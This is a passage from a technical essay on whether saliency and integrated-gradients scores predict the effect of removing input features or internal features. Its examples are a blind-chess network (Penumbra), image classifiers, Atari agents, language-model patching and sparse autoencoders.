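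Saliency might therefore predict the real effects much better than −0.208 suggests. But the correction doesn't strengthen the evidence, because it scales the 95% interval along with the estimate. If a quarter of the variance is real, the interval of −0.39 to −0.02 becomes −0.77 to −0.03. The experiment can't show whether saliency predicts the effect of removal well or barely at all.

Averaging repeated retrainings for each plane would reduce the noise. If the noise has three times the variance of the real effects, averaging five runs per plane would raise the real effects' share of the variance from 25% to 1/(1 + 3/5), or about 63%. Averaging twelve would raise it to 80%. Five runs per plane would take 520 training runs in total, and twelve would take 1,248. Each run would use 650,000 batches of 256 examples if Clark's settings stayed the same.

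### What retraining measures when two planes match

The second explanation would apply even if training had no noise. A very small network with two copies of the same input shows why. Call the copies *a* and *b*, and let the output be

y = w(a) · a + w(b) · b.

Suppose both inputs equal 1 and the correct output is 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 give the right answer. Because the inputs are identical, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays the same. If they start at 0.1 and −0.1, they end at 0.6 and 0.4.

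The gradient of the output is 0.6 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*, so both copies have substantial saliency scores. Setting *a* to zero in the trained network lowers the output by 0.6, from 1 to 0.4, as the gradient predicts. But if the network is retrained without *a*, the weight on *b* rises to 1 and the output is correct. Saliency and ablation correctly show that this network uses *a*, while the retraining test correctly shows that a network can do without it.

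A low correlation between saliency and retraining therefore doesn't show that the saliency scores are wrong. Clark himself distinguishes a feature's contribution during training from how well the network can perform without it. An ablation test on the finished network would have been closer to what the gradients measure, but he did not run one.

Removing a duplicate can still weaken the network a little. With two copies, every training step changes the total weight on the input by twice as much as with one. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, as Penumbra's does, the network with one copy may not have caught up. This might explain a small part of the 0.29-point fall when Clark removed "not own piece". It can't easily explain why the fall was only 0.01 for "all own pieces", since in both cases the other plane remained.

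Near-duplicates behave in much the same way. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) includes a simulation in which the target is x₁ + x₂, x₁ and x₂ have equal variance, and a third input, x₃, is x₁ plus a little noise. If the noise has a variance of 0.01, a model trained without x₁ can use x₃ instead and leave only about 0.5% of the target's variance unexplained, whereas a model trained without x₂ leaves half of it unexplained. The retraining test would rate x₂ about 100 times as important as x₁, although the two contribute equally to the target. According to the paper, a method meant to explain data should give x₁ the same importance whether or not x₃ is present. One version of the paper's proposed method rated x₁ and x₂ about equally in the simulation.

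Several of Penumbra's planes are exact functions of others. For example, the "definitely not opposing pieces" plane marks the squares where no sampled position has an opposing piece, which are the squares with a 0 in all six planes for possible opposing pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens and kings. It ranks 13th, and removing it changed accuracy by −0.10.

The two measures differ more clearly for the plane for possible opposing knights near the king, which ranks 4th in saliency but changed accuracy by −0.01 when removed. This plane appears to combine two lower-ranked planes, and if so, the network can rebuild it from them. A convolutional network can do this easily by adding the two bits for each square, subtracting 1 and replacing any negative result with 0, which gives 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise.

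That result is what the duplicate explanation predicts, but so many planes had effects near zero that one example can't confirm it. The two explanations are also linked, because duplicates shrink the real effects of removal, so noise makes up a larger share of the measured variance. Removing both members of a pair could help separate the explanations. If duplication is hiding the importance of "all own pieces", removing it together with "not own piece" should do more harm than removing either alone. Some redundancy would remain, since the six planes for the player's own pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens and king would still show where each of those pieces stands.

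A retrained network may also rely on information that the original network ignored. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raises this objection to the retraining test for images, where a new classifier can use other visible cues, or even the positions of the missing pixels. In Penumbra, the same plane is missing from every example, so its absence provides no information that the network could use, but the retrained network could still use other cues that the original ignored.

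Redundancy can also be partial. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) used a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on 245 correlated features. A subset of 25 came close to the best accuracy, but removing certain single features from the full set still measurably hurt performance. Similarly, a much smaller set of Penumbra's planes may provide most of the information, while a few planes still add some that the others lack. With effects this small and only one retraining per plane, noise would hide those contributions.

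### Removing the planes with low scores

Clark concludes that features with high saliency are probably the most important, and that those with low saliency may be considered for removal. The top ten features give some support to the first conclusion, but the second is more doubtful.

Removing the ten least salient planes one at a time showed no sign of harm. The average change was +0.01 points, with six rises and four falls. But the results are noisy enough that a mean of ten has a 95% margin of about 0.08 points, so the true average could be a loss of around 0.07 points per plane. More importantly, removing planes with higher scores did no worse. The average change was +0.03 for the more salient half of the ranking and +0.04 for the less salient half. These results suggest that most of the planes can be removed individually without harm, and they give little reason to choose low-scoring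 planes for removal.

Seven of the bottom ten planes describe squares that the opponent can move to or attack, such as those possibly attackable by opposing knights, bishops or rooks. These planes overlap, so when Clark removed one, the network could still use the other six. The individual results therefore don't show what would happen without all seven. The network might be able to compute attacks from the locations of the pieces, but this would need more computation and couldn't always be exact, because a piece that blocks an attack in one possible position may be absent in another.

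When features overlap, a low score is also weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant. *Sequential Feature Classification in the Context of Redundancies* (2020) found two problems with importance values in random forests. Irrelevant features scored above zero, so zero didn't work as a cutoff, and only some of the features in a correlated group stood out, although the others carried related information. Its remedy for the first problem is to shuffle a feature's values at random, measure the importance of the shuffled version, and use the resulting range as a threshold. Penumbra's constant planes provide a rough version of this threshold, but discarding all 42 varying planes that score below them would be rash, because these include the possible locations of several kinds of opposing piece.

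A safer procedure would remove a few planes, retrain, compute the saliency scores again and repeat. If one of two duplicate planes is removed, the other's score should rise, making it less likely to be removed later. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* used a method of this kind, recursive feature elimination, to reduce its 245 features to 25. For Penumbra, each step would need several training runs to distinguish the effect of removing planes from noise.

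Removing ten planes would save little in any case. Each plane takes up 8 of the 832 bytes in a synopsis, so each example would shrink by 80 bytes. Computing the planes would take less work, but the network's own computation would barely change, because only the first layer takes the planes as input.

### From accuracy to playing strength

The retraining test measures how well the network predicts actions in recorded games. Clark did not play games with the 104 retrained networks, so nobody knows how removing a plane affects Penumbra's Elo rating.

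The search affects that rating much more than any plane affected accuracy. Both versions use the same network with the same 104 planes, but the rating is 1747 with the full search and 1376 without it. That difference gives the version with the full search an expected score of about 89% against the other.

The network still matters during the search. Clark tested three ways of choosing actions in the simulated games. Sampling from the network policy gave a rating of 1727. Using the results of earlier simulations, with the policy only guiding exploration, gave 1641. The strongest version samples from the policy at positions it has visited only a few times and relies more on the results as visits increase. A plane that improves the policy could therefore improve the program's play even with search, though the search may correct some of the policy's mistakes.

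The average accuracy is also a loose measure of which features Penumbra needs. Penumbra chooses its own actions with the policy of the headset trained on the highest-rated players, and judges positions with the value estimate of the headset trained on all games. If the average covers all 14 policies, removing a plane that mattered only to the policy Penumbra uses for its own actions would change the average by one fourteenth of the change in that policy's accuracy. If a plane mattered only to the value estimate, the effect of removing it would not appear in the results.

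One of Clark's experiments gives a rough idea of how accuracy relates to strength. Penumbra uses one of the headsets to predict its opponent's actions during search. Clark varied which headset Penumbra used against the program StockyInference, and measured StockyInference's rating with each one. A higher rating means that Penumbra did worse.

| Headset used to predict StockyInference | Accuracy on its actions | StockyInference's Elo |
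|---|---|---|
| StockyInference | 45.2% | 1500 |
| Highest-rated players | 40.3% | 1474 |
| StrangeFish | 33.2% | 1528 |
| Genetic | 32.3% | 1512 |
| Trout | 21.3% | 1610 |

Very poor predictions made Penumbra play worse, but it played better with the headset for the highest-rated players than with the most accurate headset, despite a 4.9-point drop in accuracy. This difference in accuracy is about 16 times the largest effect of removing a plane. Clark found the result unexpected, and suggests that a model of a stronger opponent was more useful here than a more accurate one.

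The headset for Trout was 19 points less accurate than the one for the highest-rated players, and Penumbra's rating with it was 136 Elo lower, or about 7 Elo for each point of accuracy. At that rate, a change of 0.3 points in accuracy would change the rating by about 2 Elo. The conversion is crude because it concerns predictions of an opponent rather than Penumbra's own choices, and the table shows that the relationship isn't steady. Still, it suggests why an Elo test for each plane would be difficult. Clark's ratings for the main versions of Penumbra have margins of about 10 Elo either way after 1,000 games against each baseline program. Reducing the margin to 1 Elo would take about 100 times as many games for each of 104 networks.

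## Tests of saliency scores in image, Atari and language networks

Clark's experiment covers one network with one retraining per plane, and noise obscures most of its results. Researchers have tested saliency scores with more data on image classifiers, Atari-playing agents and language models. Some scrambled a network's weights to see whether the scores depend on them at all, while others removed features to see whether the scores predict the effect.

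### Scrambling the weights

A saliency map gives every pixel of an image a score. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared a trained network's maps with those it produced after they replaced its weights with random ones. If the map stays the same, the score can't depend on anything the network learned. They replaced the weights from the output layer downwards in Inception v3, a large image classifier, and in smaller networks trained on pictures of digits or clothes.

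Plain gradient maps changed when layers were randomized, as they should. So did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Guided GradCAM, the product of GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation, failed in the same way. The maps from both guided methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model.

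Maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores became random, and the rank correlation between the signed scores and the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed.

The outline remains because the score is 0 in any network wherever the input is 0. If half the pixels were 0 and two networks had unrelated gradients on the other half, the rank correlation between their absolute scores would still be about 0.86, because the same half of the pixels would rank lowest in both maps.

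The effect would be even stronger in chess. At the start of a game, only 32 of the 768 entries in AlphaZero's twelve piece planes for the current position are 1, and the rest are 0. By the same calculation, maps of gradient times input from two unrelated networks would have a rank correlation above 0.999. These maps always highlight the squares with pieces, so their resemblance to the position is not evidence that they describe the network. Clark's scores for Penumbra avoid this problem because they use only the gradient.

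Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Plain gradients again changed substantially, while Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive scores across most of a digit.

Later work confirmed part of this result but disputed the conclusion. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves gradients unmodified during backpropagation is sensitive to random weights. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images may explain the failures. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so even an untrained network may respond mainly to it. Correct maps for the trained and untrained networks would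 then both highlight the digit, and their similarity would not mean the method had failed.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where the correct saliency map is known and differs from what an untrained network would highlight. In one, they pasted together two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network reached about 77% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso when applied to the trained network, but both halves when applied to an untrained one. Plain gradients did the same. Both methods pass on these tasks, so the results give no reason to prefer one over the other.

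Passing is also a weak requirement, because any number that depends on the weights will change when the weights do, even if it is unrelated to the effect of removing a feature.

Scrambling Penumbra's weights would show only how much of the ranking of planes comes from learning. In an untrained network, the weights for all 104 planes are set at random in the same way, so the planes' average scores should be fairly close together. The wide range of Clark's scores therefore probably comes mostly from training, but the order of planes with nearly equal scores could depend heavily on the random starting weights.

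### Removing pixels and retraining

Clark took his retraining test from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, where Hooker, Erhan and colleagues used it to compare ways of scoring pixels. For each image, they replaced the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. They did this to both the training and test images, trained a ResNet-50 classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and repeated each training five times. The better the scoring method, the more accuracy should fall. The experiments covered 18 ways of scoring pixels and three collections of photographs: ImageNet, birds and food.

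Networks retrained on images with randomly removed pixels lost surprisingly little accuracy. With 90% of the pixels gone, a retrained network still classified 63.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.7% on intact images. A network trained on intact images classified only 0.5% of the damaged images correctly, mostly because they were unlike its training images.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random removal at every level and in every collection. Removing the pixels that these methods ranked highest left the retrained network more accurate than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad also did worse than random, but two variants did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients across the noisy copies.

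Squaring the scores without averaging them made the three basic methods perform slightly better than random removal. Squared scores rank pixels in the same order as absolute scores, so of these variants, this is the closest to Clark's use of absolute gradients. The result is weak evidence that he was right to discard the sign.

These results date from 2018 and 2019, and later work found serious problems with the test. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that the shape of the removed region can reveal the correct label. For example, a network might have to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. If a good map is used to remove the object, it leaves a blank patch on the same side, and a retrained network can infer the label from that patch. Accuracy then stays high, so the test gives the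 good map a poor score.

Rong and colleagues measured this leak by training a classifier on only the masks, the black-and-white patterns that show which pixels were removed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one of the scoring methods, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images.

They describe the leak with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask and *x*′ the image after removal. Then

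I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third offsets the second, but it disappears if the network can work out the mask from the damaged image, which is easy when every missing pixel has the same colour.

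This objection does not apply to Clark's test, because he removed the same plane from every position, so *M* is constant and both mask terms are zero. It would have applied if he had removed the highest-scoring plane in each position separately. For example, if the plane for the last opposing capture were removed only after captures, its absence would reveal that a capture had occurred.

Rong and colleagues fill each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask hard to detect. They ranked eight scoring methods under two orders of removal, most important pixels first and least important pixels first. When they filled the pixels with a fixed colour, the two rankings were unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.01). With the weighted average and noise, the correlation rose to 0.61.

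Retraining also became almost unnecessary. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, these correlations were only 0.15 and 0.09. Skipping retraining cut computing time by about 99%.

A low-compute test of this kind would be hard to copy in chess. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, with a correlation of 0.89 on CIFAR-10, so the average of a pixel's neighbours is a plausible replacement for it. In chess, it is hard to tell from the surrounding squares whether a square holds a knight.

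Song, Cha and Seo (2023) raised a more basic objection in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* and developed it further in a 2026 workshop version. Retraining measures how much information about the label is left in the data, so a map can score well without containing any information about the network it is supposed to explain.

The proof uses two coin flips, and the label is the result of the first. If a map ranks the first flip highest for one model and the second flip highest for another, removing the top feature leaves the label intact half the time. A map that ranks the first flip highest for every model gets a better result, because removing the top feature always destroys the label, but this map contains no information about either model.

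On photographs, too, a saliency map can get a better result without containing more information about the network, mainly because of blurring. Blurring makes the removed regions more compact, and compactness alone can affect accuracy. On a collection of bird images, removing half the image as scattered random pixels left 71.0% accuracy, but removing half as a single random rectangle left only 28.2%. Two kinds of blurring improved the result in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons. They still improved it in 76 and 78 of 81 with the filling method of Rong and colleagues.

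The finding also casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. Some of the two methods' advantage may come from the compact shape of the regions they remove.

Clark always removed all 64 squares of a plane, so shape plays no part in his test. The coin-flip argument still applies, because his retrainings measure what each plane adds to the information in the others, regardless of how much the trained network uses that plane.

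### Agents that play Atari games

Penumbra has a policy and a value, and saliency scores for one needn't match scores for the other. Atari agents raise the same issue, along with the question of how to remove part of a screen. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured how the agent's output changed. The policy score for a region is

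S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

where *I* is the sequence of screens, *I*′ is the same sequence with the region blurred in the latest screen, and π is the list of raw scores for all actions. The value score is half the squared change in the agent's estimate of future reward.

Greydanus and colleagues then watched videos of these scores to look for strategies. Their agent for Pong, a simple tennis game, beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly marked the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictable physics and had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this one opponent.

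The low score for the ball may also be due to the agent's memory, which carries information from earlier screens. The researchers blurred only the latest screen, so the memory may still have held the ball's position. In that case, the ball mattered but its appearance in the latest screen was redundant. The same difficulty arises with AlphaZero, whose input includes eight successive positions.

Blurring also gives a score of zero to any region that is the same uniform colour as its surroundings, because blurring it changes nothing. Such a region can still matter, for instance if it is an empty part of the screen where it is safe to move.

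*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps for game-playing agents and found that their explanations were often subjective and unfalsifiable. It proposed turning each explanation into a prediction about what would happen if the game were different. For example, Greydanus and colleagues saw that their agent for Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall, seemed to focus on a spot where it was digging a tunnel. A counterfactual test could move the tunnel and check whether the high saliency scores and the agent's behaviour moved with it.

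Atrey and colleagues evaluated three types of saliency map on Atari games and concluded that the maps are better for exploring than for explaining. On this view, a high score is a reason to run an experiment and can't replace one. Huber, Limmer and André (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that the approach takes a lot of human work. When a prediction based on a map fails, it's also unclear whether the map was wrong or the person misread it.

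Huber and colleagues wanted to compare five saliency methods without depending on anyone's reading of the maps. They tested the methods on agents for Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite, using 1,000 screens from each game. All five methods involve changing the input and observing the output. Occlusion Sensitivity covers a small square, Greydanus and colleagues' method blurs a circle, RISE applies many random masks, and LIME switches groups of similar pixels on and off. SARFA can use either covering or blurring, and it scores a region highly only if changing that region affects the chosen action more than the other actions.

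They first scrambled the agents' weights layer by layer. Most of the methods depended on the weights about as much as the best gradient methods had in earlier studies, but the blurring method's maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. Replacing the blurred circles with black ones didn't make the maps more sensitive to that layer, but measuring only the change in the chosen action did. The original formula adds up changes over all actions, so it may mostly reflect that something in the output has changed, regardless of what.

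The second test measured whether high-scoring pixels influence the agent. It began with the whole screen covered, in either black or random noise, and uncovered 84 of the 7,056 pixels at a time, highest-scoring first. If the scores are good, the agent's original output should return quickly, which makes the area under the curve large.

Huber and colleagues measured two outputs, the q-value and the advantage. The agents compute a q-value for each action, which estimates the future reward from taking it. The q-value depends on both how good the situation is and how good the action is, so they also subtracted the average q-value over all actions to get the advantage of the chosen one. The table gives the q-value results for Frostbite, where the agent jumps between ice floes. Larger numbers are better, and the last row shows the result for a map of random scores.

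| Scoring method | Black cover | Noise cover |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion with grey squares | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| RISE | 2.40 | 0.92 |
| Random scores | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Occlusion did very well when its squares matched the cover used in the test, but worse than random scores when they didn't. Under a noise cover, RISE was barely better than random. For the advantage under a noise cover, random scores beat all five methods in both Frostbite and Space Invaders. They no longer did so when the test used a different covering colour or blurring.

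A perturbation score predicts the effect of removing a feature by the method used to compute the score, but it may predict little about removal by another method. In these Atari games, black squares delete objects because the background is mostly black, whereas grey squares add something new to the screen.

Two details make the best results look better than they are. Huber and colleagues chose the settings for each method by trying 4,918 combinations on the same type of test. They also never retrained the agents, which sometimes gave a fully covered screen a higher value than the real one. The test therefore partly measures how the agents respond to screens they never saw in training.

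The results also depended on the choice of output. SARFA had the best advantage results under a black cover in three of the four games, while Occlusion was better for q-values in Pac-Man and Frostbite. In the Pac-Man maps that the researchers examined, SARFA never marked the points counter, and the other methods often did. The counter helps predict future reward but doesn't help choose a direction. A chess network has similar features. For example, an extra rook raises the value in almost any position but may have nothing to do with the best move.

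### Estimating the effect of a patch in a language model

The image and Atari studies score parts of the input. In language models, researchers usually want to score features inside the network. They measure a feature's importance by activation patching, which replaces the feature's activation with its value on another text. A model can have millions of components and sparse features to test, and each needs its own run of the model.

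Attribution patching replaces those runs with a gradient. Neel Nanda described the method in *Attribution Patching* (2023). If the activation is *a* in the original text and *a*′ in the other, the estimate is

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · dy/da.

This is the first-order Taylor approximation again, with *a*′ in place of zero. It estimates the effect for every component from one run on each text and one backward pass. Nanda found that the estimates were good for small parts of the network, such as the output of one attention head, and poor for large ones, such as the entire internal state at one position. Replacing the entire state is a large change, and a linear approximation is less accurate for large changes.

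In *AtP\** (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the errors in these estimates. They were most concerned with false negatives, components that matter but get an estimate near zero, because a researcher who uses the estimates to choose which components to test would skip them. They traced many of the false negatives to two causes.

One source of error in the gradient estimate is saturation in the probabilities by which a head divides its attention among earlier words. Suppose a head chooses between two words and gives one of them 99.9%. A patch lowers that word's raw score by 10, and its share drops to about 4%. The gradient at 99.9% is only 0.001, so the estimated fall is 10 × 0.001, or one percentage point, but the real fall is almost 96 points. To avoid this error, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention probabilities exactly for each patch and use gradients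 only for the rest of the network.

The other cause is cancellation, which can happen when a component raises the output directly and lowers it through a later layer. For example, in y = 3a − 1.5a², the first term is the direct effect and the second is the effect through the later layer. At a = 1 the two slopes are 3 and −3, so the gradient is zero. The estimated effect of changing *a* to 0 is therefore also zero, but the output actually falls from 1.5 to 0. To find such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass several times, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, so that the two effects can't cancel every time.

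Another remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path from *a* to *a*′. In the cancellation example, the slope rises from 0 at a = 1 to 3 at a = 0 and averages 1.5, which makes the estimate exact. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applied this idea to the connections between components and found sets of connections that reproduced the model's behaviour better than those found with a single gradient.

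One part of *MIB*, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, compares methods for finding a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can perform a task when everything else is ablated or patched. Gradient-based attribution was among the best approaches, along with methods that learn which connections to keep.

Gradient estimates therefore have a better record inside language models than on photographs, perhaps partly because they are estimating different things in the two cases. Patching tests the same trained network that the gradient describes, whereas the retraining test lets the network adapt. Finding circuits also requires only a roughly correct ranking, so the estimates can succeed at it despite large errors for individual components. A researcher who needs the effect of a particular feature still has to measure it.

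### Do sparse features beat random ones?

A score for a learned feature can be accurate even if the feature poorly describes what the network computes. This matters for sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary models researchers use to find sparse features in language models and in Leela. Accurately measuring the effect of removing a direction shows whether it influences the output, but not whether the direction is a separate unit in the network's computation.

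Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a version of the scrambled-weights test in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and an automated procedure rated their features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network still preserves some structure from its input text, such as which word is present, so a feature can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the network learned.

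In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues tested the autoencoders themselves, first on artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features because different sets of directions can describe the same data, just as a point on a map can be located by its distances north and east or by its distances northeast and northwest.

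Three baselines for real language models used fixed random values for either the features' directions or the patterns of when features are active. The table compares these baselines with fully trained autoencoders.

| Measure | Random baselines | Trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's output by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

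The trained autoencoders were slightly better on two measures and no better on the third, which comes closest of the three to measuring the effect of removing a feature. *MIB* reports a similar result from a separate comparison of methods for locating a given concept inside a model, in which sparse features did no better than the model's ordinary neurons.

The baselines are only partly random, since training could still adjust the parts that weren't fixed. A model with thousands of random directions can learn to combine a few of them for almost any purpose. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that an individual sparse feature corresponds to something the network uses. But it means a large effect from editing the feature is weak evidence of this on its own. A useful control would remove a random direction of the same size from the same activations and compare the two effects.

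## Integrated gradients and new input features in an AlphaZero-style chess network

Clark removed planes from a chess network and looked for a loss of accuracy. In *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, Czech, Blüml and colleagues (2023) mostly added planes instead. They measured the gain in Elo of an AlphaZero-style network with the added planes, then scored each plane using integrated gradients. They report an improvement of up to 180 Elo, which corresponds to an expected score of about 74% against the unmodified network, and conclude that the integrated gradients scores confirm that the new features are effective.

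### The new planes

The original network has 39 input planes. They resemble AlphaZero's, except that they record the last eight moves by their starting and target squares instead of repeating the whole board eight times. The new version drops two of these planes and adds 15, for a total of 52.

| Change | Planes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Added | 1 | All pieces of the player to move |
| Added | 1 | All pieces of the opponent |
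| Added | 1 | Checkerboard pattern |
| Added | 5 | Difference between the players in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens |
| Added | 1 | Whether the only two bishops left are on opposite colours |
| Added | 1 | Pieces giving check |
| Added | 5 | The player's own number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens |
| Removed | 1 | Colour of the player to move |
| Removed | 1 | Move number |

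The added planes contain no new information about the position, because the network could compute all of them from the planes it already had. Czech and colleagues argue that supplying them spares the network from computing them. That is plausible for the material counts, since a convolutional network needs several layers to compare pieces in opposite corners, whereas a material plane has the count on all 64 squares from the start.

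The removed planes contained information of their own. Czech and colleagues dropped the colour plane because the network might favour White regardless of the position, since White often has an advantage.

They trained the networks on more than a million games between human players rated above 2200, and repeated each training with three random seeds.

### How much of the gain comes from the inputs

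The 180 Elo comes from two changes made together, the second of which is to the value. The original network outputs a single number *v* and learns by reducing (z − v)², where *z* is the result of the game. The new one outputs win, draw and loss probabilities and the number of half-moves left, as Leela does, and computes *v* as the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A dead draw and a wild position that either side could win both have v = 0, but the new network can give them different win, draw and loss probabilities.

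Czech and colleagues also tested each change separately.

| Change | Policy accuracy | Value loss | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | 58.63% to 58.67% | 0.4448 to 0.4371 | 96.7 ± 30.4 |
| New value outputs | 58.50% to 58.73% | 0.4406 to 0.4356 | 33.2 ± 19.0 |

The two gains add up to only 130 Elo, about three quarters of which comes from the inputs, and the study does not divide the full 180 Elo between the two changes. The 180 figure comes from a tournament with a reimplementation of AlphaZero's own architecture, while the separate test of the inputs appears to have used a different convolutional network. Elo gains from two changes also do not necessarily add up. The combined gain was smaller in two chess variants, crazyhouse and atomic chess.

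The new inputs barely affected the policy, whose accuracy rose by 0.04 percentage points, much less than the spread of 0.17 between training runs. The value loss fell by 1.7%, far more than its spread between runs. Better value estimates can still make the program stronger, because the search uses them.

Clark's retraining test measured only the accuracy of the policies, so it would have missed an improvement like this one.

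### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the slope of the output along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. The score for input *i* is

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(i) dα,

where *F* is the output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the path, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough. The baseline represents the absence of information. For photographs they use a black image, and they recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero.

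The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output at x and at the baseline x′. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because integrating a function's slope along a path gives its total change.

If only one input differs from the baseline, completeness makes its integrated gradients score equal to the effect of resetting it to the baseline. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, but with a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives a score of 1, which is how much the output falls when x is reset to 0.

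With two inputs, an input's score can differ from the effect of removing it. An example is again the capped sum y = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at x₁ = x₂ = 1, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) illustrate with a small network in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Both gradients are zero at that point. On the path from a baseline of zero, both inputs equal α and their sum is 2α, so the slope for each input is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that. The average slope is ½, which gives each input a score of 1 × ½ = 0.5. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, but setting just one of the inputs to zero leaves *y* unchanged at 1.

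Shrikumar and colleagues regard this as a weakness of removal tests, which can underestimate features whose contribution has saturated. Their view is reasonable if the aim is to divide credit for the output among the inputs. But 0.5 is a wrong prediction of the effect of removing one input, and other functions give the same score with different removal effects.

| Output, with both inputs at 1 | Score of each input | Loss from setting one input to 0 |
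|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂): either input is enough | 0.5 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2: the contributions add | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ · x₂: both inputs are necessary | 0.5 | 1 |

The first row resembles a chess piece with two defenders when one would be enough, and the last resembles a checkmate that needs both a queen and a bishop. The two scores add up to 1 in every row, but the two removal effects add up to 0 in the first row and 2 in the last. A different path from the baseline would not fix this mismatch, because completeness would still make the scores add up to 1.

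Removing an input can change the output even if the input's score is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with both baselines at 0. Along the path from the baseline, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁ and gives x₂ a score of zero. But setting x₂ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients with axioms. They distrusted removal tests, partly because removing a feature can create an unfamiliar input, which can lower the output by itself. One of their axioms requires interchangeable inputs with equal values to receive equal scores, and they argued that only the straight path always satisfies it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, cite counterexamples to the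 2017 uniqueness claims and give four new sets of axioms that single out the method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats such results as a stronger case for integrated gradients, but notes that each one fixes the path and the class of methods in advance. None of these axioms requires a score to match the effect of removing one feature among several.

### Which planes scored highest

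Czech and colleagues used the average of all their validation positions as the baseline and averaged each plane's scores for the value output. In the original network, the planes for individual piece types had the largest scores, some positive and some negative. Among the new features, the two planes showing all of a player's pieces scored highest. The move history and the king's position scored low. The researchers warn that the king's score may be misleading, because the king is always on the board and its position can raise or lower the value.

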